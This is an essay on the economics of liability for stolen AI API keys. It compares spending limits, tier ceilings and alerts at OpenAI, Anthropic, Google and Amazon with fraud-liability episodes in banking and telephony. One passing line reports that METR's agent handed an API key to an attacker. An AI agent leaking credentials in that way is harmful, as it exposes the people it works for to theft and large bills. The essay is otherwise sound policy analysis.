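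**The limit might interrupt useful work.** If a limit costs more than $390 per account per year, including the jobs it stops, care alone is cheapest. A laboratory could lose that much in one night of stopped jobs. Making the provider pay for every theft would work badly here, because the provider would save $780 by setting a $20 limit even if it cost the customer $1,000 in lost work. This supports letting customers raise the limit if they bear more of the extra risk.

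**The limit might work slowly.** Suppose the provider's meter runs hours behind, so that a theft costs $20,000 before the limit stops it. A limit alone then costs $220, while a limit plus care by the customer costs $125. Care is worth far more than before, even though the provider's meter causes the problem. A $1,500 share of the loss would give customers a reason to spend up to $7.50 on care, much less than it would be worth to both sides together.

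**A thief might copy files as well as use the model.** A spending limit doesn't prevent copying in the first minute. If the average theft also cost the customer $10,000 in lost data, care would save another $50 a year, even under a cap on usage charges. In *Least-Cost Avoiders in Online Fraud and Abuse*, Edelman (2010) says that the operators of online systems could prevent or reduce much of the harm their users suffer. For stolen data, the provider's ability to do so depends on whether it limits what each key can open.

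### What a stolen $80,000 really costs

A theft billed at $80,000 usually causes a smaller loss. The bill uses the provider's list price, which includes profit and a contribution to costs the provider would have had anyway, such as salaries and model development. The real loss from the usage is the cost of serving the thief plus the value of anything else the computers could have been doing. Anything the customer pays beyond that is a transfer to the provider.

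Suppose serving requests costs the provider 40% of list price, which is another invented figure. The thief's usage then costs $32,000 to supply, and a provider that collects the whole bill makes $48,000 from the theft. If customers pay for everything and take care, the provider makes an average of $240 per account per year from thefts. A hard limit would reduce that to $6. Adding the limit would therefore cost the provider $254 per account per year, with $20 for the limit itself and $234 in lost profit.

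Even if a provider doesn't want thefts, its managers may see no loss in the accounts that would justify hiring engineers to prevent them. A provider that had given the credits away, as METR's had, would see a loss because it couldn't bill anyone for the stolen usage. At 40% of list price, the theft from METR would have cost its provider $240,000.

Using the real cost also changes the best combination of precautions. If only the cost of service is counted, a limit alone costs $28 per account per year and both precautions cost $29, so the customer's care is no longer worth $5. Care becomes worthwhile again if the average theft causes more than $200 of other harm, such as the time needed to replace the key or the damage the thief does to strangers. That much harm seems likely for most businesses, but the case for making customers bear part of the loss then depends more on this other harm than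 on the size of the bill.

Several things reduce the provider's profit from theft, and some could turn it into a loss:

- **Refunds and unpaid bills.** At 40% of list price, a provider loses money if it collects less than 40% of the value of stolen usage. If it collects less than about 35%, it loses enough to make the $20 limit worth buying for its own sake. A team that goes bankrupt over an $82,000 bill pays little or nothing, so providers may already have a reason to protect their smallest customers. The incentive is weakest for medium-sized companies that can afford to pay but can't negotiate their contracts.
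- **Displaced capacity.** If the thief's requests crowd out those of paying customers, the real loss approaches list price. Anthropic's accounts suggest that capacity can be expensive. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, it then had an operating loss on revenue of $17 billion. Neither result shows what one more request costs, because a company can profit on each request and still lose money after paying for research.
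- **Reputation.** The $48,000 profit is what the provider would earn on $80,000 of ordinary sales. If news of the theft drives away customers who would have spent more than that, the provider is worse off. But most thefts never reach the news, and people who need a particular model may stay anyway.

Providers could remove the profit by charging victims only the cost of service, as some telephone companies did by settling for wholesale rates. The customer in the example would then owe $32,000, and the provider would break even if it collected the money. But the provider would have no reason to spend $20 on a limit, since the customer would repay whatever the theft had cost. Billing at cost would be fairer to the victim, but preventing thefts would save the provider money only if it bore some of the loss itself.

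## The limits and defaults AI providers ship now

A provider can profit from stolen usage when the victim pays the bill, but in 2026 providers gave customers new ways to limit that usage. Torii, which sells subscription-management software for businesses, counted five new or restored spending controls on major AI and cloud products between June 18 and August 26. Most such controls are off until the customer turns them on, and customers generally still pay for usage the controls fail to stop.

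### Why a hard limit leaks

A hard limit rejects new requests once an account's running total of costs exceeds a ceiling. This total is difficult to keep up to date. The provider can't calculate a request's exact cost in advance because it doesn't know how long the model's answer will be, and many computers may be serving the account at once, each of which has to report its usage to a central record. Providers therefore usually add up the costs afterwards, so requests that arrive before the total is updated still go through.

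Google says this delay is about ten minutes for the caps in AI Studio, its tool for building with Gemini. Google announced the caps in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026), which makes users responsible for any excess charges during the delay. According to Google's *Billing*, batch jobs and agent sessions may also run past the cap.

Google Cloud has separate caps that cover a few more services. According to *Manage spend cap budgets*, when a cap is reached, Google finishes requests already in progress and bills the customer for any excess. It advises setting the cap slightly below the customer's real limit. The caps use estimated costs at list price because final costs can take more than a day to appear. The estimates ignore discounts, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would lose service after spending about $800.

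OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that recorded spending can "slightly exceed" the limit. OpenAI gives no figure for its delay and doesn't promise to absorb the excess.

The cost of a delay depends on how fast the thief spends. Ten minutes of usage would cost about $286 at the average rate of the theft from the three developers in Mexico, and $1,250 at the rate the Brazilian tire shop reported. One Reddit post listed in dev.ua's *Developers at Google Cloud were on the verge of bankruptcy* describes a loss of about $7,500 in five minutes. At that rate, ten minutes would cost about $15,000, or 60 times the lowest monthly ceiling that Google sets for paying accounts. Another post describes an $1,800 charge on an account with a $100 limit. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer calls the ten-minute gap an unacceptable risk for students and start-ups and asks for a cap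 that works instantly.

A provider can shrink the excess by limiting how fast an account can spend. On June 23, 2026, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026) recorded a new section in Google's documentation about rate limits based on an account's spending and billing history. OpenAI rejects some requests when an account's traffic rises too quickly, mainly to protect its own systems. It advises its heaviest users to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, but a thief who followed that advice could still increase usage fivefold in an hour.

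A provider could also reserve the highest possible cost of a request before running it, as a gas station reserves an amount on a card before the driver pumps. OpenAI already does something similar with tokens, counting each request against the account's per-minute limit at its estimated size or the maximum length the customer allowed, whichever is greater. Money is harder to count because different kinds of tokens have different prices, but a limit only needs a rough estimate. Google's ten-minute delay is therefore probably a result of how it built its billing system, and other providers could probably avoid it.

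### Ceilings, limits and prepaid credit

Providers assign each account a monthly ceiling, which rises as the customer spends more. Customers can also set their own limit below it. The table shows both as of late 2026. The figures for Anthropic's ceilings come from My Weird Prompts' *The Time Tax on API Access*, an informal source that may be out of date.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
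|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly ceiling for paying customers | $500, $5,000 or $200,000 | Reportedly $100, $500, $1,000 or $200,000 | $250, $2,000, or $20,000 to more than $100,000 |
| What raises the ceiling | Buying $100 of credit in total, then $500; automatic | Reportedly buying $40 of credit, then $200, then $400 | Paying $100 and waiting 3 days, then paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days; automatic |
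| Hard limit the customer can set | For the organization or a project | For the organization or a workspace | For a project |
| How customers pay | Mostly with prepaid credit | With prepaid credit, or monthly invoices for some | New users prepay by default; some older accounts pay afterwards |

The ceilings rise in very large steps. Under OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer who has bought $500 of credit in total, perhaps over several years, can use up to $200,000 in a month. Stephen and Babar say Google's tiers are meant to manage demand and share access fairly. A ceiling set for that purpose may be unrelated to what a particular customer normally spends.

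Prepaid credit protects small accounts better. A thief can spend only the balance, plus whatever gets through before the provider notices it has run out. When a Google customer's balance reaches zero, every key on the account stops working. If usage continues, the balance becomes negative and Google deducts the difference from the customer's next purchase. In *How to set organization usage limits?*, an OpenAI customer warned that an account could stay negative for hours before OpenAI shut it off.

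Automatic top-ups remove most of this protection. Google recommends them to avoid interruptions and lets customers limit how much they add each month, but the customer has to set that limit too. Without it, the account refills whenever it runs low, and spending can continue up to the provider's ceiling.

OpenAI's spending limits haven't always stopped usage. In *Project limits not being respected*, a customer set a $1 budget on a test project, went over it, and got only a warning email. The customer wrote that OpenAI support had confirmed that project limits no longer stopped usage. OpenAI restored hard limits on July 22, 2026, according to Torii. Customers must turn on "Enforce a hard limit", or usage continues past the monthly limit. In March, the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) had written that OpenAI's budgets halted access, so even a reporter covering spending caps apparently mistook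 an alert for a limit.

A thief who has only an ordinary key can't raise these limits, but an intruder who takes over the account may be able to. Under OpenAI's *Spend Limit*, one command sent with an administrator's key deletes the organization's hard limit. Google lets any project editor change the project's cap in AI Studio. Providers could make this harder by delaying any increase or by requiring a second person to approve it, as in the dual control that Choice Escrow refused.

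Amazon sells AI models through its Bedrock service and normally bills for them after use. Its general budgeting tool sends alerts, and customers can set it to withdraw permissions when spending passes a threshold, but it has relied on billing data that Amazon refreshes only a few times a day. According to Torii, Amazon added cost controls to Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, on August 6, 2026. Those controls limit a single run of an agent, whereas OpenAI's and Google's limits cover a month of usage.

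Torii reports that Anthropic has also introduced a budget for a single agent session. If an agent repeats a failing request all night, the budget stops it after a few dollars while the company's other agents keep working. The budget does much less against a thief with a stolen key, who can start another session or call the model directly.

Customers of OpenAI and Google can get a similar effect by giving each agent its own project. Digital Matters' *AI API Spending Limits* (2026) recommends a separate project or workspace for each client or website, each with a hard cap and an alert at about half of it. According to the guide, none of the three providers offers rate limits for individual keys, so the project is the smallest unit a customer can control. Creating a project for each agent is workable for ten agents but laborious for thousands. Sharing a project is risky too, because Google Cloud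 applies one limit across a project's office AI app, agent platform and coding tools, and a runaway coding agent could use up everyone else's allowance.

### Alerts and leaked keys

Google has the most automatic anomaly detection among the tools described here. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, announced on July 28 that Google would compare each project's daily AI costs with its past pattern and alert the customer to unusual changes before the final costs appeared. Customers don't have to choose a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers set alerts at particular amounts, which help only if the amounts are sensible.

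None of these alerts stops the traffic. In another of the Reddit posts that dev.ua lists, a customer says Google detected $975 of fraud, sent one email at 11 p.m., and let the bill grow to $18,596.

Providers are more willing to act when they find a key in public. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, scans public projects for credentials and notifies the companies that issued them. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they disable keys that leak publicly. Logan Kilpatrick, who manages Google's AI Studio, told developers that the company can often detect exposed keys and disable them automatically, according to dev.ua. In October 2024, Krebs on Security reported that Amazon had added Bedrock to the services it blocks when it finds a customer's credentials online.

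These scans miss keys that never appear in public, such as those that thieves took from Railway or that METR's agent gave to an attacker. Judging by GitGuardian's figures on old leaked secrets, they also miss many keys that do appear in public.

A key that expires quickly limits the loss, however the key leaks. In 2025 Amazon introduced Bedrock keys that last at most 12 hours, along with longer-lasting ones. An agent can work overnight with a 12-hour key, and the customer's software can fetch a new one for the next job. But a thief who controls the customer's server may be able to fetch new keys too.

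### Google's changes in 2026

Google changed its controls more than the other providers in 2026, partly because it had more to fix. In August 2025, an error in its billing system charged developers for images they never generated. One reported a bill of more than $70,000. Google promised refunds, but developers had no hard limit that could have stopped the charges. According to PPC Land, one developer's bill rose by $200 in 20 minutes after they had deleted all their keys.

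When Truffle Security published its findings about Maps keys in February 2026, new Google Cloud keys were still unrestricted by default and worked with every service enabled in their project. Google had begun blocking exposed keys from accessing Gemini in December 2025. Leon reports that Google also planned to make new AI Studio keys work only with Gemini, block leaked keys by default, and notify their owners.

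**Spending caps and tiers.** On March 16, Stephen and Babar announced the project caps, the monthly ceilings and the automatic upgrades. The ceilings took effect in April. On March 23, Google began requiring some new users to pay in advance. Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend* presents prepayment as a way to avoid surprise end-of-month charges.

Stephen and Babar didn't mention the billing error or any theft. They compared the ceilings to those on "other platforms in the industry". PPC Land says it is unclear whether the August error prompted the caps or only sped them up. Thefts may have added urgency, since the Mexican team lost its $82,314 a month before the announcement. But Google had probably begun work on the caps before that theft, because a new billing control takes time to build.

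The automatic upgrades soon contributed to a large bill for Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant. He had an A$10 budget alert and an account on Google's second tier, which had a $2,000 ceiling. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, an attacker found an app that Davies had published months earlier and sent requests through it overnight. When the account passed $1,000, Google moved it to the top tier without notice, raising the ceiling to between $20,000 and $100,000. The bill reached about US$18,400, though Google appears to have waived it.

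An account that starts with a $250 ceiling could move to a higher one in the same way. If customers pay afterwards, Google may charge their cards during the month, whenever spending reaches a set amount. Those payments count toward the next tier even if a thief did the spending. The waiting periods of 3 and 30 days protect only new accounts, since older ones have already passed them. Once Google had collected $1,000 from an older account, its ceiling could rise to as much as $100,000. Google says upgrades usually take effect within ten minutes.

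Google also counts spending on its other cloud products toward a customer's tier. The tire shop paid about $44 a month for Maps, so it would have reached $1,000 in about two years and could have qualified for the top tier without ever using Gemini. The Mexican team, at $180 a month, would have qualified in six months. Thieves ran up the team's $82,314 bill before Google had ceilings, but a top-tier ceiling might not have stopped them.

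Stephen and Babar described the upgrades as a way for customers to grow with less friction. Google could keep that benefit by ignoring payments from any month in which spending suddenly jumped, or by emailing the customer for approval before raising the ceiling.

**Restrictions on keys.** Google's changes to keys have the clearest cause, because they fix the problem that Truffle Security reported. From May 7, Google blocked unrestricted keys that had long gone unused. On June 19 it rejected the remaining unrestricted keys, saying this would prevent unauthorized usage and billing risks. The "authorization keys" that Google planned to require from September work only with Gemini by default.

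The June change applied to old keys as well as new ones, unlike some earlier reforms. Google started restricting Firebase keys automatically in May 2024, but Colavo Ground, a South Korean software company, said on Google's forum that the policy never applied to a key Firebase had created for it in 2016. In April 2026, attackers used that key to run up about $67,000 of Gemini charges in 19 hours, according to dev.ua.

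The new keys won't help much when a thief steals one from a laptop or server, because they still work with Gemini, the service the thief wants to use. They also wouldn't have protected Davies, whose attacker never had the key. Google's own system attached it to each request that arrived through the public app.

After a private preview, Google released spending caps for the wider Google Cloud platform in public preview on July 28 and made them generally available in November. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that customers still pay for overruns. Nambi presented the caps as protection against runaway models, infinite loops and very large queries, and didn't mention stolen keys. Demand from companies running agents was therefore probably the main reason for the caps, which would also explain why several providers introduced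 similar controls that summer.

Before 2026, a Google Cloud customer who wanted a hard stop on spending had to build one. *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* (Aleinikov, 2026) describes the usual method, a small program that disconnected the project from its billing account when a budget alert arrived. The billing data lagged by hours, and disconnecting the account shut down everything in the project, including its databases, whereas the new caps pause only one service.

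They also leave several gaps:

- **Coverage.** Each cap applies to one project and one service. A customer with 20 projects that use two AI services would need 40 caps, although software can create them. An intruder who set up a new project would start without any cap.
- **Eligible services.** The caps cover the Gemini API, Google's agent platform and two services for running code. They don't cover ordinary rented servers or databases, so an agent that rents a hundred servers by mistake can still run up a large bill.
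- **Ineligible customers.** Customers who buy Google Cloud through a reseller can't use the caps.
- **Monthly resets.** Google lifts every cap on the first of the month. If nobody has revoked a stolen key by then, the thief can spend the whole amount again.
- **Lifted caps.** If a customer lifts a cap to get a service running again, the cap won't work for the rest of the month unless the customer also raises its amount. Someone who does this in a hurry during a theft could leave the account unprotected.

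### Customers who didn't want a limit

The argument against strict limits is that stopping an agent can do more damage than letting it overspend. For example, an agent that stops halfway through issuing refunds could leave a shop's accounts in a mess. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt live services, and Google, in its notice about its new ceilings, advised customers to check their usage to "prevent service disruption".

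Some agents also handle spending limits badly. OpenAI returns the same general error code, 429, whether an account has reached its spending limit or is sending requests too quickly. A more detailed code distinguishes the two, but an agent that checks only the general code may keep retrying until the following month.

Google's ceilings angered some customers. Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, asked why Google couldn't "just charge us and let us pay". Tania_Dase wrote in *Gemini API Tier Upgrade Not Working* that she had spent nearly $2,000 but hadn't received the automatic upgrade. The ceiling had completely blocked her company's live app, and she couldn't raise it herself or get an answer from support. Jonathan said in *Urgent* that the ceiling had held up his company's release for several days. Google start-up credits had covered most of the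 company's usage, and he didn't know whether they counted toward the next tier.

In *Billing account downgraded from Tier 3 to Tier 1 unexpectedly*, a company reported that Google had moved it from the top tier to the lowest paid tier without notice. The company had set its own spending cap of £3,000 and had spent £1,126 that month. The new tier's limit was about £188, so Google paused the company's service.

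These customers have good reason to complain, but mostly about limits they couldn't change and support staff who didn't reply. The company with the £3,000 cap wanted a limit and had chosen a sensible one. A default limit that customers could raise within minutes would have avoided most of these outages.

Some outages would still happen. An agent may reach its limit overnight, when nobody is awake to raise it, and Google says a service can take up to an hour to recover after a customer lifts a cap. A thief can also cause an outage by using up the customer's allowance, as Leon points out. Customers can reduce this risk by giving their live service its own project, separate from their experiments, with a higher cap.

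An hour's outage may well cost a large company more than a theft would, but for a team that spends $180 a month, theft is a much greater risk than an outage.

### What protects a customer who changes nothing

Most customers keep the default settings, and even careful customers overlook some settings. Davies had used separate billing accounts, a key for each project, two-factor authentication and audit logs. After the attack, he found nine Google Cloud safety features that could have prevented it but were off by default.

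| Protection | Default in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly ceiling set by the provider | On at OpenAI and Google, reportedly at Anthropic | Often far above normal spending, and rises automatically |
| Prepaid credit | On for most new accounts | Automatic top-ups can refill the balance during a theft |
| Rejection of unrestricted keys | On for the Gemini API | Doesn't affect stolen Gemini keys |
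| Blocking of keys found in public | On, though not every key is caught | Misses keys stolen privately |
| Alerts for unusual AI spending | On at Google Cloud | Don't stop the usage |
| Hard limit that the customer chooses | Off | Protects only customers who know about it |
| Separate budget for each agent or project | Off | Takes work to set up and maintain |

The defaults protect new customers best. Someone who opens a Gemini account in December 2026, pays the minimum $10 in advance and doesn't turn on automatic top-ups can lose about $10, plus whatever a thief spends before the billing system records the usage. A new OpenAI customer who has bought $5 of credit is in a similar position.

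Small businesses with older accounts have much less protection. Many opened them for another Google service, such as Maps, and may still be billed after use. Google is moving these accounts to prepaid billing for Gemini, but until it does, a firm that has paid Google $1,000 over several years may have a ceiling of $20,000 or more. That is at least 111 times what the Mexican team normally spent in a month.

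Google could correct this with a default limit based on past spending. It already has the figures to set one, because its new alerts use estimates of what each project normally spends on each AI service.

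## Whether making providers pay improves security

Supporters of a liability cap expect AI providers to improve their spending controls, and turn them on by default, once providers bear the losses. Nobody has tried this with AI accounts, but four episodes in banking and telephone service show how companies behaved when they paid for fraud and when their customers did. Factors other than liability also differed in each case, so none is a clean test.

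### Cash machines in Britain and America

In the early 1990s, British bank customers who found a cash withdrawal they hadn't made had to prove the bank wrong. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes banks telling such customers that they were lying, mistaken, or the victims of their own friends or relatives. In the United States, after a New York court believed a customer, Dorothy Judd, over Citibank's experts, the Federal Reserve required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating.

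The two countries used similar machines under opposite rules. Anderson reports in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that American banks "suffered much less fraud" than European ones while spending less on security, because they had a motive to spend the money well. Banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands became careless, and widespread fraud followed. The comparison helped start the economic study of computer security, and people still cite it as evidence that liability should fall on whoever runs the system.

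The evidence for this claim is weaker than its reputation suggests. The 2001 paper gives no figures and refers readers to the 1993 one, which contains no fraud rate for either Britain or the United States. Its only national loss figure is for Italy, where losses from card forgery were almost 0.5% of the money that cash machines paid out. Anderson had interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read statements from victims and searched the literature, while working as an expert for hundreds of customers who were suing British banks. These methods are good for learning how thefts happen but can't show how often, and the victims who came forward mostly had a grievance against their bank.

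In June 1992, a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. During the lawsuit, the admitted error rate rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson guessed it was one in 10,000. Better figures may not have existed, because British banks turned complaining customers away at the branch and kept no central record of complaints. They couldn't have spotted a pattern of theft if there was one.

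The evidence on spending is stronger. Anderson, in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), reports that British banks had bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. By late 1990, only about 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centers had installed the hardware. Anderson argues that British banks wanted it to help them contest customers' claims, whereas American banks could gain only the security benefit and mostly decided that it wasn't worth the price. In riskier cities such as New York and Los Angeles, American banks bought cameras, which could show who had taken the money.

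In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls that the spending gap puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard, with British banks growing lazy because laws shielded them. Because this explanation came after the facts were known, it deserves less confidence than one that has passed a new test.

Individual cases make this believable. A police constable named Munden complained about six withdrawals totaling £460, and his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank had investigated none of the 150 to 200 other transactions its customers were disputing. Dishonest employees also had less to fear at a bank that always blamed its customers for disputed withdrawals. An AI provider that treats every request with the right key as valid usage could lose track of thefts of its customers' keys in the same way.

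American banks refunded customers who complained, and false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. British bankers said that doing the same would bring an avalanche of false claims. The $15,000 estimate is old and comes from cash withdrawals, which are small and can be checked on camera.

In a Norwegian case, a thief used a stolen card to take 18,000 kroner, although the card's limits should have allowed only 11,000 in total from cash machines and shops. The bank insisted that the customer was responsible but refunded the 7,000 kroner above the limit without explanation. Google, by contrast, charges customers for usage that runs past their caps.

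### Calling cards and company switchboards

American telephone companies in the early 1990s are a closer comparison because they faced both rules at once. Federal law capped a customer's liability for a stolen calling card at $50. But when thieves made calls through a business's switchboard (PBX), the business generally owed the full charges, as the toll-fraud rulings confirmed.

According to the FCC's 1993 notice, a group of customers led by the Securities Industry Association argued that long-distance companies had cracked down hard on card fraud, which cost the companies money, and that hackers had therefore moved on to customers' own equipment. The group said the companies had no incentive to help prevent that kind of fraud.

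AT&T replied that the difference was technical. It checked each calling card against a database before connecting the call, which gave it a chance to screen and block calls. Calls from a company's switchboard went through no such check, so AT&T couldn't readily screen or block them.

AT&T was probably right about what its network could do in 1993. But someone had decided to build the database, and the $50 limit may have been one reason. It wasn't the only one, since a telephone company needs to know that a card is valid to bill for the call. The notice has no figures comparing card losses with switchboard losses over time, so we can't tell how large the crackdown was or whether it caused thieves to move. Card fraud continued, as thieves still watched people enter their numbers at payphones and sold the numbers.

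The claim that companies had no incentive is also too strong. In the 18 months before the notice, they had begun offering more services to detect switchboard fraud, including AT&T's NetProtect, MCI Detect and SprintGuard, though nobody had made them liable for the fraud. The threat of regulation may have prompted some of these services.

Two other episodes in the notice fit the incentive argument better. Around 1990, telephone companies were losing tens of millions of dollars because some switchboards didn't tell the network that someone had answered a call, so the companies couldn't bill for it. The FCC changed its equipment standards to stop this, but the warning rule meant to protect customers from toll fraud never came into force. Mobile phone companies were themselves losing an estimated $100 million to $300 million a year to fraud, and they started checking phones before connecting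 calls. This greatly reduced "tumbling", in which a phone changes its identity after every call. Thieves who copied a real customer's identity into another phone could still pass the check, and that kind of fraud kept growing.

Detection had similar gaps. Local telephone companies looked for a burst of checks on one card, but a thief who worked out the threshold could stay under it, and a single very long call produced only one check. An AI provider would find misuse easier to detect, and couldn't use AT&T's excuse, because it checks the key and measures usage on every request.

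### America's move to chip cards

Card issuers used to bear most of the loss when a thief used a counterfeit card in an American shop. In 2011 and 2012, the card networks announced that from October 1, 2015, the merchant would pay if the card had a chip and the merchant's terminal couldn't read it. If both sides had the technology, or neither did, the issuer would still pay. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, which makes copied data nearly useless to a forger.

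Merchants and issuers responded quickly. According to a February 2025 briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, purchases made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Other countries had switched earlier, often under government mandates, so American companies might have followed eventually. But the networks had set the date of the liability change years ahead, and adoption took off after that date, so the change very likely explains much of the speed.

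The effect on fraud is harder to see. The briefing covers debit cards and separates networks that usually ask for a PIN from Visa, Mastercard and Discover, which traditionally relied on a signature.

| Fraud per $100 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Counterfeit cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 cents | 9.1 cents |
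| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | 1.1 cents | about 1.6 cents |
| Lost or stolen cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 1.6 cents | 4.5 cents |

On the signature networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 cents per $100 by 2017 and then climbed back. This may be partly because American cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals copy the stripe using devices hidden in gas pumps and cash machines, then put it on a card with a deliberately damaged chip so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud in 2021 was around 0.1 cents per $100. Those countries also generally require a PIN, which helps prevent fraud with lost and stolen cards. The American signature networks never required a PIN, and in 2018 they dropped the signature requirement too.

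Commerce Bank's *EMV cards are resulting in a 76 percent drop in card-present fraud* repeats a much more favorable figure from Visa, but it applies only to merchants that accept chips (EMV is the name of the chip standard). A forger turned away by one shop could try another that still used the stripe. The 76% drop is good evidence that the technology works where merchants install it, but not that fraud fell as much across the country.

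There is clearer evidence that the shift moved losses than that it reduced them. An earlier Kansas City Fed study found that merchants' loss rate on in-person, signature-based purchases rose sixfold after the shift. By 2021, merchants on the signature networks were losing 7.9 cents per $100, issuers 4.3 cents and cardholders 2.5 cents.

*Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, by the economist Fumiko Hayashi (2025), found no surge in remote fraud as a proportion of remote spending, although many people believe that chips pushed fraud onto the internet, where the chip does nothing. On the signature networks, the rate rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before the shift, and then by about two cents in each of the next two-year periods. American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* quotes an industry survey in which online and other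 remote purchases rose from 44% of debit fraud cases in 2018 to 70% in 2019, but that share can rise simply because other fraud falls or people shop online more.

Many other countries did see a surge in online fraud. Hayashi suggests that American thieves had less reason to move online because in-person fraud remained fairly easy, and that online merchants already had better defenses by 2015 than foreign merchants had when their countries switched. Total online losses still grew a great deal because remote spending on the signature networks rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021.

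These figures come from larger card issuers, which account for more than two-thirds of debit spending. Hayashi had to assume how that spending was split between shops and the internet, and there are no comparable estimates for credit cards after 2016. Nobody can observe what fraud would have been without the shift, and counterfeiting might have risen well above nine cents.

Cardholders' losses rose over the same period, although neither the law nor the networks' consumer protection rules had changed. On PIN networks, their losses from remote fraud rose from 0.2 cents per $100 in 2017 to 2.8 cents in 2019. Hayashi doesn't know why. Customers may have become slower to report fraud, or issuers may have become stricter about refunds. If issuers did become stricter, a legal cap on customers' losses would protect AI customers only to the extent that it was enforced.

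### Britain's reimbursement rule

The newest evidence comes from Britain, where banks must now repay many victims of authorized push payment fraud. In this fraud, a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves, so the bank receives a genuine instruction from its customer.

Since October 7, 2024, the victim's bank has had to refund up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, and the bank that received the money must cover half. The regulator had proposed a limit of £415,000 but cut it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. A bank may deduct up to £100 from each claim. It may also refuse a customer who wasn't cautious enough, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to be cautious.

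The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It covers payments within Britain through Faster Payments, the near-instant transfer system, but not payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between a person's own accounts. A similar rule covers large same-day transfers.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), in data it updated on July 30, reports that banks returned £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were eligible, so the average refund per eligible claim was about £1,050. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days. In the first quarter of 2026 they repaid £72.6 million, the most in any quarter so far.

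The 88% excludes every claim that a bank ruled ineligible. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, counts all confirmed scam losses and finds that the refunded share rose from 54% to 65%. After the rule took effect, firms that had signed an earlier voluntary refund code repaid between 48% and 94% of losses, while the others repaid between 21% and 45%. Some of the variation between firms comes from differences in how they keep records and in which scams their customers fall for. But one firm refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer hadn't been careful, while others refused none for that reason.

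Frontier Economics gathered monthly data from 23 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments and conducted 25 interviews. It compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule, leaving out the months between because firms were already preparing for it. Scam losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000, though it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of smaller scams.

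Every British firm came under the rule at the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Frontier Economics instead looked at which firms improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some of those didn't cut it at all.

The incentive argument predicts this pattern, but chance could also produce some of it. Firms often do better the year after an unusually bad one and worse the year after an unusually good one, regardless of the law. The worst firms also tended to have the weakest controls and may have been catching up anyway.

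The interviews strengthen the case. One firm that hadn't signed the voluntary code said the rule led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". The firm added detection models, held risky payments for checking, and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Firms that had already been refunding customers mostly said the rule sped up work they were already doing. Interviewees might have exaggerated their response to impress the regulator, though they had less reason to credit it to the rule.

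The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the fall to the policy. That goes further than the evaluation, which found that the rule was a key driver but couldn't measure how much of the fall it caused.

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, disagrees more strongly. It argues that counting scams by payment date gives an incomplete picture, because victims of investment and romance scams may take a long time to realize what has happened. It also says that refunds are "not stopping fraud". Its own figures, which count claims when banks close them, show an increase in 2025. Frontier Economics answers that many of those claims concern payments made before the rule, and that the two sets of data broadly agree once investment scams are left out. That seems right, but it means nobody yet knows whether investment scams fell.

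Banks' total refunds didn't change, because they repaid a larger share of a smaller loss. They spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and paperwork, so the estimated net benefit to the country was £17 million to £29 million.

Some thieves probably moved to payments that the rule didn't cover. Losses from scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and if unreported scams fell as much as reported ones, the net result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefit was positive, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is a reasonable judgment, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule.

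**Whether customers became careless.** Banks refused about 3% of claims for lack of caution, and the share didn't rise. They rejected 0.5% of claims by value as false, although a few firms suspected more fraud than they could prove. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, so most people couldn't have been relying on it. A cap for AI accounts might affect behavior more, because developers would learn about it from their contracts or colleagues.

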